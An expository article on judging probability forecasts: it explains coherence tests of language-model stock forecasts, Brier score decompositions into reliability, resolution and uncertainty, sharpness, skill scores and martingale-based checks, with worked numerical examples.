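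Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 dates at random between August 15 and December 23, 2025, and two stocks for each, giving 100 stock-days. The model gets the 60 scaled returns and their dates, but not the company's name, and forecasts the next day's return. That return falls into one of four bins: below −1 standard deviation, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. The questions cover 14 events, which are the four single bins, the six pairs and the four triples, leaving out "no bin" and "any bin". The model answers each question in a fresh session, without access to its other answers, much as if different users had asked.

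Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 forecasts. Most came from GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI published ten days before the first possible date in the sample, so it can't have trained on the outcomes. The mean guaranteed profit against its forecasts was $0.0021 per dollar staked. The profit reached a tenth of a cent per dollar on 48 of the 100 stock-days and a full cent on six. Rounding to four decimals could explain at most $0.00005 per dollar.

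GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the fifteen models. Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent, gave the trader a profit of 0.199, or about 20 cents per dollar, nearly a hundred times as much as GPT-OSS-120B did. The models' Brier scores on the same events ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Even so, the rankings by coherence and Brier score largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit but only 32 in Brier score. Some of the other models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would make their Brier scores misleadingly good.

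Several versions of the experiment changed only the prompt. Adding the number of past returns in each bin made GPT-OSS-120B more coherent, as expected if miscounting was part of the problem. Telling the model to count the returns itself, start from those proportions and then apply its judgment made it much less coherent. The trader would have made no profit from a model that stopped after counting correctly, since counts from a single list are always consistent with each other. Naming the company raised the trader's profit slightly, and adding a news headline about it raised the profit much more.

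Irrelevant remarks had a similar effect, and the worst raised incoherence about tenfold. The two most damaging were remarks that the user's gut feeling was around 70% and that the user felt really optimistic. Even a mention of a phone battery at 70% raised the profit significantly. Averaging five repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. But when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the profit fell almost to zero. The model had no new information about the stock, but it had all the numbers that had to add up in one place.

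### What empty forecasters would score

The results below are calculated from the 14 events in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment. They are not experimental results, because the experiment did not include any uninformative forecasters.

The complete test does catch the constant 0.5 forecaster. It prices each of the four bins at 50 cents, so a trader can sell a ticket on every bin at those prices, collect two dollars and pay out only one. That is a profit of 0.25 per dollar staked, more than a trader could make from any of the 15 models. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens.

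A forecaster that treats all four bins as equally likely answers 0.25 for a single bin, 0.5 for a pair and 0.75 for a triple. These answers all come from one distribution, so the guaranteed profit from betting against it is zero. Its Brier score is also the same whichever bin comes up, because exactly one of the four single-bin events, three of the six pairs and three of the four triples always happen.

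| Events | Forecast | Squared errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 single bins | 0.25 | 1 × 0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625 | 0.75 |
| 6 pairs | 0.50 | 6 × 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 4 triples | 0.75 | 3 × 0.0625 + 1 × 0.5625 | 0.75 |
| All 14 | | | 3.00 |

The mean is 3/14, or 0.214, within the range of the 15 models but near its weaker end. This forecaster uses no return data, yet it would be more coherent than all 15 models and more accurate than at least one.

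The forecaster is not completely uninformative on this panel, because it gives triples a higher probability than single bins and triples do happen more often. But it gets that from the wording of the question, and it gives the same 14 answers for every stock on every day. Counting the bins a question names is enough to lower the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.214, so 0.25 is the wrong baseline for these scores.

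A slightly better-informed forecaster might know that returns cluster around zero and use a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, assigning about 15.9% to each outer bin and 34.1% to each inner one. Its forecasts also ignore the stock and the date and are perfectly coherent. Its Brier score is about 0.172 when the return lands in an inner bin and 0.276 when it lands in an outer one. If returns really were normal, they would land in the inner bins 68.3% of the time, and the average score would be 0.683 × 0.172 + 0.317 × 0.276, or about 0.205. That is roughly in the middle of the models' range.

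Real daily returns usually cluster more tightly around zero than a normal curve, with a few very large moves. This clustering would help the forecaster. If 76% of the 100 returns fell in the inner bins, its score would equal the best model's 0.1966. With only 100 returns, chance could easily shift its score by 0.005 in either direction, so it is hard to say how it would have ranked.

Uninformative forecasts do relatively well on stock returns because tomorrow's return is close to unpredictable, so even an excellent forecaster can't do much better than long-run frequencies. That may be why the models' Brier scores are so close together. Knowledge would make a bigger difference in forecasts of elections or court cases, and Andrews and Sarkar warn that their results may not carry over to other subjects. But the guaranteed profit of zero doesn't depend on the subject.

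A model could also lower its measured incoherence by averaging its answers with the quarter forecaster's. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is convex, meaning that the profit from an average of two sets of forecasts is never more than the average of the two profits, so an equal average would at least halve the model's incoherence. Putting nine tenths of the weight on the quarter forecaster would bring even Mistral Small's 0.199 below 0.02, without the model learning anything about any stock.

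### Certainty about one outcome

Andrews and Sarkar describe the opposite extreme, a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. It is coherent whichever events the evaluator asks about. On the 14-event panel, it gives 1 to the seven events that include the top bin and 0 to the other seven. The coherent forecasts fill a tetrahedron in which each corner represents certainty in one of the four bins. This forecaster sits at the top bin's corner, and the quarter forecaster sits at the centre.

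The Brier score easily separates the corner, a forecaster certain of the top bin, from the centre. On a day when the top bin comes up, the certain forecaster scores a perfect 0. On any other day, eight of its 14 answers are completely wrong and it scores 8/14, or 0.571. If returns were normally distributed, it would average about 0.48, more than twice the worst model's score. The guaranteed profit is zero in every case. Andrews and Sarkar note that it would also be zero for a model that had memorised the actual returns. A forecaster can therefore get a perfect result on the guaranteed-profit test whether it is always right, uninformative or confidently wrong.

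Scoring rules can't show which of two coherent forecasts is better until outcomes are available. Predd and colleagues prove that, under any proper scoring rule, each of two different coherent forecasts scores better than the other in at least one possible world. The quarter forecaster scores better than the normal-curve forecaster when the return lands in an outer bin and worse when it lands in an inner one.

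### Forecasts that range from 0 to 1

An evaluator might let forecasters answer with a range of probabilities, so that one with no information could say so. The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of such ranges, which Miranda explains in terms of prices in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*. For a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, the bottom of the range is the most the forecaster would pay, and the top is the least it would sell for. It doesn't trade at prices in between. A forecaster that answers "between 0 and 1" to every question will buy a ticket only for nothing and sell one only for the full dollar, so no trader can make it lose money.

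Walley calls this forecast vacuous. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2018) notes that it avoids sure loss and also meets his stricter standard of coherence for ranges. Ranges avoid a sure loss if at least one probability distribution fits inside all of them, and every distribution fits inside ranges from 0 to 1.

The vacuous forecaster can even pass a test that uses outcomes. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls ranges calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. For the 14 stock events, the vacuous forecaster's lower ends sum to 0 and its upper ends sum to 14. Seven of the events always happen, so its ranges are calibrated.

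This forecaster also cannot learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the problem, known as belief inertia, by treating the range as a committee whose members hold every probability from 0 to 1. Suppose some evidence is ten times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. A member who started at 0.5 moves to 0.91, and one who started at 0.01 moves to 0.09. But the members at 0 and 1 stay where they are, and the others still cover every number in between, so the range doesn't change. Walley accepted this and called such forecasts "rather trivial models", suited to complete ignorance and of little practical use. He thought that a forecaster with a slightly narrower range could learn reasonably well.

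An evaluator who checks the width of the ranges will notice that a range from 0 to 1 is uninformative. An uninformative forecast of 0.25 for a bin is harder to spot, because it looks like an estimate no matter who made it.

### Adding more questions

Since the linear program already covers every rule of probability, the only way to make the test harder is to ask about more events. Andrews and Sarkar point out that the guaranteed profit can then only rise or stay the same, and for real models it rises. When GPT-OSS-120B forecast two stocks at once, adding the 16 questions about pairs of bins, one for each stock, increased the profit by 0.0024. The profit also rose when Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of questions at eight and only linked them more tightly, both across two stocks and across two days.

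The equal-weights forecaster gives each of the 16 pairs 1/16, and its profit stays at zero. Adding coherence checks can never exclude this forecaster, because each new question only divides the possible worlds more finely, and the forecaster can always spread its weight over the new list. A longer panel therefore increases the uninformative forecaster's advantage over a model that tries to use the evidence.

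The inability of coherence tests to detect uninformative forecasts matters most on questions that haven't resolved, which is also where tests that need no outcomes are most useful. To show that their method works on such questions, Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, between three and four times the figure for the next day. The quarter forecaster would score zero on all three. Its answers to these questions may not be far from the best available, since nobody knows much about one day's trading in 2035. But it would also score zero on ten-year questions where knowledge does help, such as whether a treaty will survive, and nobody could compute a Brier score to show that its forecasts were uninformative until the ten years were up.

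## The weather forecaster who always gives the base rate

Weather forecasters usually know by the next day whether it rained, so they have long been able to check their calibration. A forecaster who gives the base rate every day passes that check.

In 1920 the meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck published a comparison of the probabilities in 123 rain forecasts with how often it rained, and *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints his table. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29% (23%) and 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49% (53%), which is good calibration. But it rained on 52 of the 123 occasions, so someone who had said 42% every time would have looked even better calibrated.

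In 1950, Brier published the opposite case, a series of 85 forecasts in which rain followed only about half of those that put its chance at 80% or more, and 7% of those that put it below 20%. The high forecasts were far too high, but a farmer could still have used the series to tell when rain was more likely. These forecasts fail a calibration check that a forecaster can pass by always giving the base rate.

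In 1963 the meteorologist Frederick Sanders showed how to measure the two qualities separately. He described forecasting as sorting occasions into groups by how likely rain seems, then labelling each group with a probability. He showed that the Brier score is the sum of a term for the sorting and a term for the labels. In 1973 Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, split the sorting term.

### One hundred questions

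Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions and 30 of them turn out yes. A base-rate forecaster gives every question a probability of 0.3. Its squared error is 0.7² = 0.49 on each yes and 0.3² = 0.09 on each no, so its Brier score is (30 × 0.49 + 70 × 0.09) / 100 = 0.21.

A sorting forecaster can tell some of the questions apart. It gives 0.6 to 40 questions, of which 24 turn out yes, and 0.1 to the other 60, of which 6 turn out yes. Both forecasts match the observed frequencies, so it is also calibrated, and it scores 0.15. An overconfident forecaster sorts the questions the same way but says 0.8 instead of 0.6. It scores 0.166, which is worse than the sorting forecaster but still much better than the 0.21 for always giving the base rate.

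To see where these scores come from, take one group of questions that all get the same forecast f, and let o be the share of them that turn out yes. A yes costs (1 − f)² and a no costs f², so the average cost in the group is

o(1 − f)² + (1 − o)f² = (f − o)² + o(1 − o).

Both sides multiply out to o − 2of + f². Averaging over all the groups, with each group counting in proportion to its size, gives Sanders's version:

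Brier score = average of (f − o)² + average of o(1 − o).

The first average is the calibration loss, also called the reliability term, although a larger value means less reliable forecasts. It is zero if every label matches the frequency in its group. The second average is the refinement loss. It doesn't depend on the labels, and it is zero only if every group is all yes or all no. For the overconfident forecaster, the calibration loss is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.016 and the refinement loss is 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.15.

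Murphy's step was to compare the refinement loss with what it would be if the forecaster didn't sort at all. With all the questions in one group, it would be b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. That is 0.21 here, and Murphy's decomposition calls it the uncertainty. The group frequencies o average out to b, so the average of o² is b² plus the average of (o − b)². The refinement loss is therefore b(1 − b) minus the average of (o − b)², and that last average is the resolution. Putting this into Sanders's version gives

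Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 on 40 questions, 0.1 on 60 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 on the same 40, 0.1 on 60 | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.166 |
| 0.1 on the same 40, 0.6 on 60 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

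The last forecaster in the table has the right groups but the wrong labels. Its resolution is as high as the sorting forecaster's because resolution ignores the labels. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) gives the extreme example of a stock analyst who forecasts 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on whenever the market is about to rise, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on whenever it isn't. This analyst would have perfect resolution, and anyone who worked out the code could predict perfectly whether the market would rise.

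Relabelling a forecaster's probabilities can repair calibration loss if the record is long enough to show how often the event followed each one, and if that pattern lasts. It can't repair the base-rate forecaster's refinement loss, because that forecaster gives the same probability every time and changing it changes all 100 forecasts together.

Real forecasts tend to have better calibration than resolution. If we treat each of Hallenbeck's forecasts as the midpoint of its ten-point band, the reliability term is about 0.003, the resolution 0.055 and the uncertainty 0.244, which gives a Brier score of about 0.193. Nearly all of that score is the uncertainty that remains after subtracting the resolution. Yates shows much the same for a Chicago rain forecaster whom Murphy and Robert Winkler studied in 1977, and whose record was much closer to perfect calibration than to perfect resolution.

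The reliability and resolution terms can mislead when the groups are small. Suppose the base-rate forecaster adds random digits and says 0.3001, 0.2998, 0.3004 and so on, never repeating a number. Each of the 100 questions is then its own group, so every group is all yes or all no. The measured resolution is 0.21, the highest possible, and the reliability term is also about 0.21. The Brier score correctly stays at 0.21, but an evaluator who looked only at resolution would be misled. Evaluators avoid this by grouping nearby forecasts together, which loses some information. For example, merging Hallenbeck's groups into two, below 50% and above, cuts the resolution from 0.055 to 0.041.

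Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Sanders called the refinement loss "resolution", so lower was better, while Murphy used the word for the amount by which sorting lowers the score. Others call either quantity "sharpness".

### Imitating a forecaster by adding noise

Refinement can also be defined without a scoring rule. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) compare two calibrated forecasters, A and B. A is at least as refined as B if randomly blurring A's forecasts can produce a calibrated set of forecasts with the same statistical behaviour as B's.

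Suppose an imitator sees only the sorting forecaster's numbers. When the number is 0.6, the imitator says 0.5. When it is 0.1, the imitator rolls a die and says 0.5 on a six and 0.1 otherwise. On average, this raises 10 of the 60 forecasts of 0.1 to 0.5, and one of those 10 questions turns out yes. The imitator then has 50 questions at 0.5, of which 25 turn out yes, and 50 at 0.1, of which 5 turn out yes. The imitator is therefore calibrated, with a resolution of 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.17.

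The imitation doesn't work in reverse, because random blurring can only mix groups together, and the share of yeses in a mixture lies between the shares in its parts. Someone who starts with groups at 0.5 and 0.1 can't produce a calibrated 0.6 by blurring them.

Any calibrated forecaster can imitate the base-rate forecaster by ignoring its own forecast and always saying 0.3, so the base-rate forecaster is the least refined of them. DeGroot and Fienberg call it "well-calibrated but clearly useless". The most refined forecaster says only 0 or 1 and is always right. Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, illustrates both extremes with a place where it rains on 50 of 100 days. A forecaster who says 0.5 every day and one who is certain and correct every day are both perfectly calibrated.

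Between these extremes, the ordering can't rank every pair of forecasters. For example, a second forecaster could give 0 to 40 questions, none of which turn out yes, and 0.5 to the other 60, of which 30 do. Both this forecaster and the sorting forecaster are calibrated, but neither can reproduce the other's forecasts by blurring its own. Blurring the sorting forecaster's groups at 0.1 and 0.6 never produces a forecast below 0.1, and blurring the second forecaster's groups never produces one above 0.5. They are better informed about different things, and both have a Brier score of exactly 0.15.

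The average of two calibrated forecasters can be uncalibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg average the always-right forecaster with the base-rate forecaster. With a base rate of 0.3, the averaged forecast is 0.65 whenever the event happens and 0.15 whenever it doesn't. The event therefore follows a forecast of 0.65 100% of the time and a forecast of 0.15 0% of the time.

Masnadi-Shirazi objects that refinement has nothing to do with how good a forecaster is. If two forecasters have the same air-pressure readings, there is one correct probability of rain for each reading, so two calibrated forecasters should agree. Only different data could make one more refined than the other. But this holds only if forecasters respond to every difference in their data, and a base-rate forecaster doesn't. It can have the barometer reading and still forecast 0.3. Low refinement can mean that a forecaster lacks evidence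 or that it ignores the evidence it has, and the forecasts alone don't show which.

### Other scoring rules

All of this also holds for proper scoring rules other than squared error. DeGroot and Fienberg showed that any proper scoring rule for yes-or-no questions splits into calibration and refinement parts. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the three-term version to every strictly proper scoring rule (one whose expected score is best only when the forecast is the true probability) and to questions with more than two answers, such as rain, hail, snow or sunshine.

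The general version needs three sets of forecasts. One is the forecaster's own. Another gives every question the base rate. The third keeps the forecaster's groups but replaces each label with the frequency in its group, so it is the relabelled version. Then:

- uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecasts;
- resolution is how much better the relabelled forecasts score than the base-rate ones;
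- reliability is how much worse the forecaster's own forecasts score than the relabelled ones.

Under a proper scoring rule, neither resolution nor reliability can be negative. The logarithmic score, for example, equals −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
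| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| 0.6 on 40 questions, 0.1 on 60 | 0 | 0.147 | 0.611 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 on the same 40, 0.1 on 60 | 0.042 | 0.147 | 0.611 | 0.506 |

Resolution is zero under a strictly proper rule only if every group has the same frequency as the whole set. So an evaluator who finds zero resolution under one strictly proper rule will find it under all of them. Bröcker also proves that if one forecaster can imitate another, the imitator's resolution is at least as high under every such rule.

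When neither forecaster can imitate the other, their ranking can depend on the scoring rule. The forecaster that says 0 and 0.5 ties with the sorting forecaster on the Brier score but has a better logarithmic score, 0.416 against 0.464, because the logarithmic rule gives it more credit for the 40 questions where it was certain and right. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that if a forecaster's calibration loss shrinks towards zero under the Brier score, it also does so under every bounded proper rule, meaning one in which no single penalty is infinite, but that refinement comparisons don't carry over in the same way.

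Foster and Hart explain that every decision has a proper scoring rule built into it, so the choice of rule matters. Suppose an organiser runs an outdoor event every day for 100 days, of which 30 are rainy. Rain costs $100 unless there is a tent, and a tent costs $40 to hire, so hiring one is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 0.4. With the base-rate forecaster, the organiser never hires a tent and loses an average of $30 a day. With the sorting forecaster, the organiser hires a tent on 40 days and is caught in the rain without one on 6, which costs an average of $22 a day. The overconfident forecaster leads to the same decisions and the same average cost, because 0.6 and 0.8 are both above 0.4.

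If the tent costs $70, the organiser should hire it only when the chance of rain is above 0.7. Neither calibrated forecaster ever gives a chance that high, so the average loss with either is $30 a day. The overconfident forecaster's 0.8 leads the organiser to hire a tent on 40 days when the chance of rain is only 0.6, which raises the average loss to $34. The extra $4 is the calibration loss for this decision. Calibration keeps the organiser from being misled, but a forecast needs resolution to save money compared with relying on the base rate.

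Some popular actuarial measures of how well predictions discriminate between cases don't fit this framework. Delong and Wüthrich (2026) show in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* that the Gini score, which insurers often use, in effect weights errors differently for each set of predictions. They recommend the terms of Murphy's decomposition instead.

### Sharpness and resolution

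Unlike resolution, sharpness can be measured without outcomes, which makes it tempting for questions that will stay open for years. One simple measure of sharpness is the variance of the forecasts, their average squared distance from their own mean. The base-rate forecaster's variance is zero, so it would immediately fail a test of sharpness.

If a forecaster is calibrated, the variance of its forecasts equals its resolution. Each forecast f equals o, the observed frequency among the cases given that forecast, and the mean forecast equals the base rate b, so the average of (f − mean)² equals the average of (o − b)². Without calibration, variance and resolution can be very different.

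| Forecaster | Sharpness (variance) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 on 40 questions, 0.1 on 60 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 on the same 40, 0.1 on 60 | 0.118 | 0.06 | 0.166 |
| 1 on 30 questions picked at random, 0 on 70 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.42 |

The overconfident forecaster is almost twice as sharp as the sorting forecaster but knows exactly as much. The random picker is as sharp as a forecaster can be at this base rate. On average, only 9 of the 30 events it calls certain happen, and it misses 21 others that do, so it knows nothing about which events will happen and its score is twice as bad as the base-rate forecaster's. Its answers are also coherent if the 100 questions are logically unrelated, since they describe a single possible world. Adding a sharpness requirement to a coherence test would therefore exclude the base-rate forecaster and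 still let the random picker pass.

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) made it a principle that sharpness is useful once calibration is established. They were worried about a test that economists and meteorologists used for forecasts of quantities such as temperature or wind speed. Each forecast is a probability distribution, and the evaluator records the share of its probability below the value that occurred. If the forecasts are right, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

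Gneiting and colleagues tried the test on simulated weather. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number from a bell curve centred on zero to represent the current state of the atmosphere, then drew the outcome from a second bell curve centred on that number. An ideal forecaster knew the first number. A climatological forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes and gave it every time, which is the equivalent, for quantities, of always giving the base rate. The shares were evenly spread for both. The 90% ranges contained 90.0% of outcomes for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological one. Two other forecasters with deliberately distorted forecasts also passed.

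The two forecasters differed in the width of their ranges, which averaged 3.29 for the ideal forecaster and 4.65 for the climatological one. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommended maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means a forecaster should express as much certainty as it can while its stated probabilities still match how often events occur.

Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, objects that this works only for forecasters that are already calibrated. The statistician Alexander Tsyplakov, who proved a precise version of the principle in 2011, had the same doubt about its practical use. Real forecasts are rarely perfectly calibrated, and a forecaster may have to accept some miscalibration to use more information. Applied strictly to the 100 questions, the principle would disqualify the overconfident forecaster, which scored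 0.166, and keep the base-rate forecaster, which scored 0.21.

Pohle instead proposes minimising miscalibration and maximising resolution together, which by Murphy's decomposition is equivalent to optimising the expected score. In practice, the two approaches differ less than they seem to, because Gneiting and colleagues also rank forecasters by proper scores.

Pohle's version also shows how a forecaster with real information can score worse than one with none. In a simulation like the one above, with forecasts of the mean and squared error as the score, the climatological forecaster scores 2 and a fully informed one scores 1. Another forecaster measures the state of the atmosphere with a faulty instrument and uses the reading as its forecast. If the instrument's errors have a variance of 0.5, that forecaster scores 1.5. If they have a variance of 2, it scores 3, which is worse than the climatological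 forecaster. Its resolution is still 0.33, so it is informative despite its bad score, and if it shrank each reading to a third of its size, its score would improve to 1.67.

### Calibration without knowledge

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid proved that a forecaster who updates coherently over a long sequence of events always expects to be calibrated, and he drew damaging conclusions for the theory of coherence. That expectation is based on the forecaster's own probabilities. A forecaster that gives equal weight to every possible world assigns 0.5 to each of the 100 questions, and under that distribution the chance of 30 or fewer yeses is about 1 in 25,000. When exactly 30 turn out yes, the forecaster has broken no rule of coherence, even though its starting distribution made that outcome almost impossible.

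A forecaster can also be calibrated without any beliefs about the subject. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who can randomise can guarantee calibration in the long run, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes to make the forecasts fail.

One simple procedure of this kind uses only the numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and records how often a yes has followed each. If some number roughly matches its record, or has no record yet, the forecaster uses it. If none does, yes must have come too often after 0 and too rarely after 1. It must then also have come too often after some number on the scale and too rarely after the next one up. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, with the odds set so that, whether the answer is yes or no, the expected increase in the gap between one number and its record offsets the expected decrease in the other's.

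The randomness is necessary because an opponent who knew the next forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise, and then no forecaster would be calibrated.

A forecaster that follows this procedure never reads the questions. Its calibration loss shrinks to almost zero, so its Brier score is roughly the uncertainty minus any resolution it gains by accident. In the long run, it does at least about as well as someone who knew the base rate from the start. It needs to see outcomes as it goes along, so it couldn't be used on a batch of questions that all settle in 2028.

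A similar trick works on machine-learning classifiers, programs that pick an answer from a list and attach a confidence to it. Silva Filho and colleagues describe a common test called confidence calibration, which checks calibration only for the answer the classifier gives the highest probability.

Suppose a classifier answers 500 easy questions with 99% confidence and gets 95% right, then answers 500 hard ones with 75% confidence and gets 65% right. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy is 7 percentage points, and its overall accuracy is 80%. Replacing all 1,000 confidences with 0.8 reduces the gap to zero and leaves the answers, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. But the confidences no longer indicate which answers to trust, and their Brier score worsens from 0.143 to 0.16. A report that gave only accuracy and the calibration gap would show a clear improvement.

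### The skill score

Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, because the uncertainty term depends on the questions. Yates gives the example of two doctors who estimate the chance that each patient has a disease. The first scores 0.13 and the second 0.23. Lower scores are better, but only the second doctor did better than always giving the base rate. Among the first doctor's patients, 10% have the disease, so saying 0.1 every time would have scored 0.09. Among the second doctor's patients, 45% have it, so saying 0.45 every time would have scored 0.2475.

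The skill score puts this comparison into one number:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score) / (reference forecaster's Brier score).

The skill score is the share of the reference's score that the forecaster removes. Sanders used it in 1963, as a percentage, with the climate average as the reference. If the reference is the base rate of the questions, the skill score equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty. The sorting forecaster gets 1 − 0.15/0.21, or about 0.29. The overconfident forecaster gets 0.21, the base-rate forecaster gets 0, and the one that always says 0.5 gets −0.19. In Yates's example, the first doctor gets −0.44 and the second gets 0.07.

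Yates also gives a simpler measure of whether a forecaster separates yes from no, which is the average forecast on questions that turn out yes minus the average on questions that turn out no. These averages are 0.50 and 0.21 for the sorting forecaster, and both are 0.3 for the base-rate forecaster. For any calibrated forecaster, the gap between them equals the skill score. The gap is harder to interpret when a forecaster isn't calibrated. The overconfident forecaster has a gap of 0.40, larger than the sorting forecaster's, because more extreme labels widen the gap.

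A forecaster can have a positive skill score without being able to tell one question from another, because the reference forecast may be poor. Nobody knows the base rate of a set of questions until the outcomes are in, so the reference comes from past records. Brier worked through a case in which the records suggested rain on 20% of days, but it rained on 30%. Always saying 0.2 scores 0.22 and always saying 0.3 scores 0.21, so the second forecast has a skill score of about 0.05 relative to the first, with zero resolution. Brier thought the second forecaster deserved some credit for seeing that the period would be wetter than usual. Yates agrees that choosing the right constant takes knowledge. A banker would estimate the share of personal loans that end in default much more accurately than most people would.

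Mixed sets of questions cause a similar problem. The sorting forecaster's 40 high questions could all be about rain in winter and its 60 low ones about rain in summer. It would then need to know only the two seasonal averages. An evaluator who scored the seasons separately would find that it gave the base rate in each and had zero resolution. Whether a skill score of 0.29 is impressive depends on how much of it comes from differences anyone could look up.

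How much resolution is possible depends on the subject and on how far ahead the forecaster looks. Pohle analysed forecasts of inflation and economic growth from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and found no sign of miscalibration. Forecasts for the next quarter were much worse than those for the current quarter, and in the decomposition the whole drop came from a loss of resolution. The resolution of the Bank of England's forecasts also fell towards zero as the horizon grew.

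Pohle lists three possible reasons for low resolution: the forecaster may use information badly, the forecaster may lack information that others have, or the outcome may be unpredictable from anything known at the time. In the last case, the base rate is the best possible forecast, so the informed forecaster and the uninformative one will both say 0.3.

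## The forecast that never moves

Coherence checks compare a forecaster's answers to different questions. Evaluators can also look at how the forecaster revises its answer to one question as news arrives. A rational forecaster's revisions should have no predictable direction.

### Why updates have no predictable direction

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.3 chance that parliament will ratify a treaty this year. A committee votes on the treaty next week, and the forecaster thinks it has a 0.4 chance of approving it. If the committee approves the treaty, the forecaster will raise the forecast to 0.6. Otherwise, the forecaster will lower it to 0.1. The average of the two later forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is today's forecast. This is the expected-evidence check applied to the forecaster's own future forecasts. If the forecaster said 0.35 today and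 planned the same two updates, it would expect to lower its forecast by 0.05 on average, so it should do so now.

The forecaster can still predict that the forecast will either fall by 0.2 or rise by 0.3, and that the fall is more likely. The larger size of the rise offsets its lower probability, so the expected change is zero. Probability theorists call a sequence a martingale when its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value.

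A forecast that stays at 0.3 all year is a martingale too, since its next value is always 0.3, whatever the committee does.

Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, relate the martingale property to calibration. They consider repeated forecasts of one event, such as daily forecasts, starting on Monday, of Saturday's weather. They call the sequence calibrated if each forecast equals how often the event happens, given that forecast and all the earlier ones. A sequence is calibrated exactly when it is a martingale and is still one after the outcome, written as 1 or 0, is added to the end.

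Their definition of calibration lets a forecaster use only part of its information, as long as it keeps using whatever it used before. A forecaster that repeats the base rate until the end is therefore calibrated at every step. If it repeats the wrong number, such as 0.3 for questions that turn out yes half the time, it violates the definition only at the last step, when the outcomes arrive.

### The Martingale Score

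A single update proves little, since a forecaster at 0.7 may have a good reason to move to 0.8. A pattern over many questions is stronger evidence. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for what they call belief entrenchment, in which high forecasts tend to go higher and low forecasts lower regardless of the evidence. For each question they take an early forecast p and a later one, and call the change Δ. Then they fit a straight line that predicts Δ from p. The Martingale Score, M, is the slope of that line:

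M = Σ(p − p̄)(Δ − Δ̄) / Σ(p − p̄)²,

where p̄ and Δ̄ are the averages over all the questions. If the updates have no predictable direction, M should be close to zero on a large set of questions. A positive M is a sign of entrenchment, and a negative M means that high forecasts tend to fall and low ones tend to rise.

The table shows some invented forecasters on four questions, of which the first and the last turn out yes.

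| Forecaster | First forecasts | Last forecasts | M | Brier score of last forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes entrenched | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.35, 0.65, 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Retreats to the middle | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.45, 0.55, 0.7 | −0.35 | 0.27 |
| Adds 0.1 every time | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Never moves | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0 | 0.30 |
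| Learns every answer | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always says 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0/0 | 0.25 |

The forecaster that never moves gets a perfect score of 0, because every Δ is zero, which makes the numerator zero. This only works if its first forecasts vary across questions. If they are all the same, the denominator is also zero and the score is undefined. The proof by He and colleagues that a rational forecaster scores 0 assumes that the first forecasts vary.

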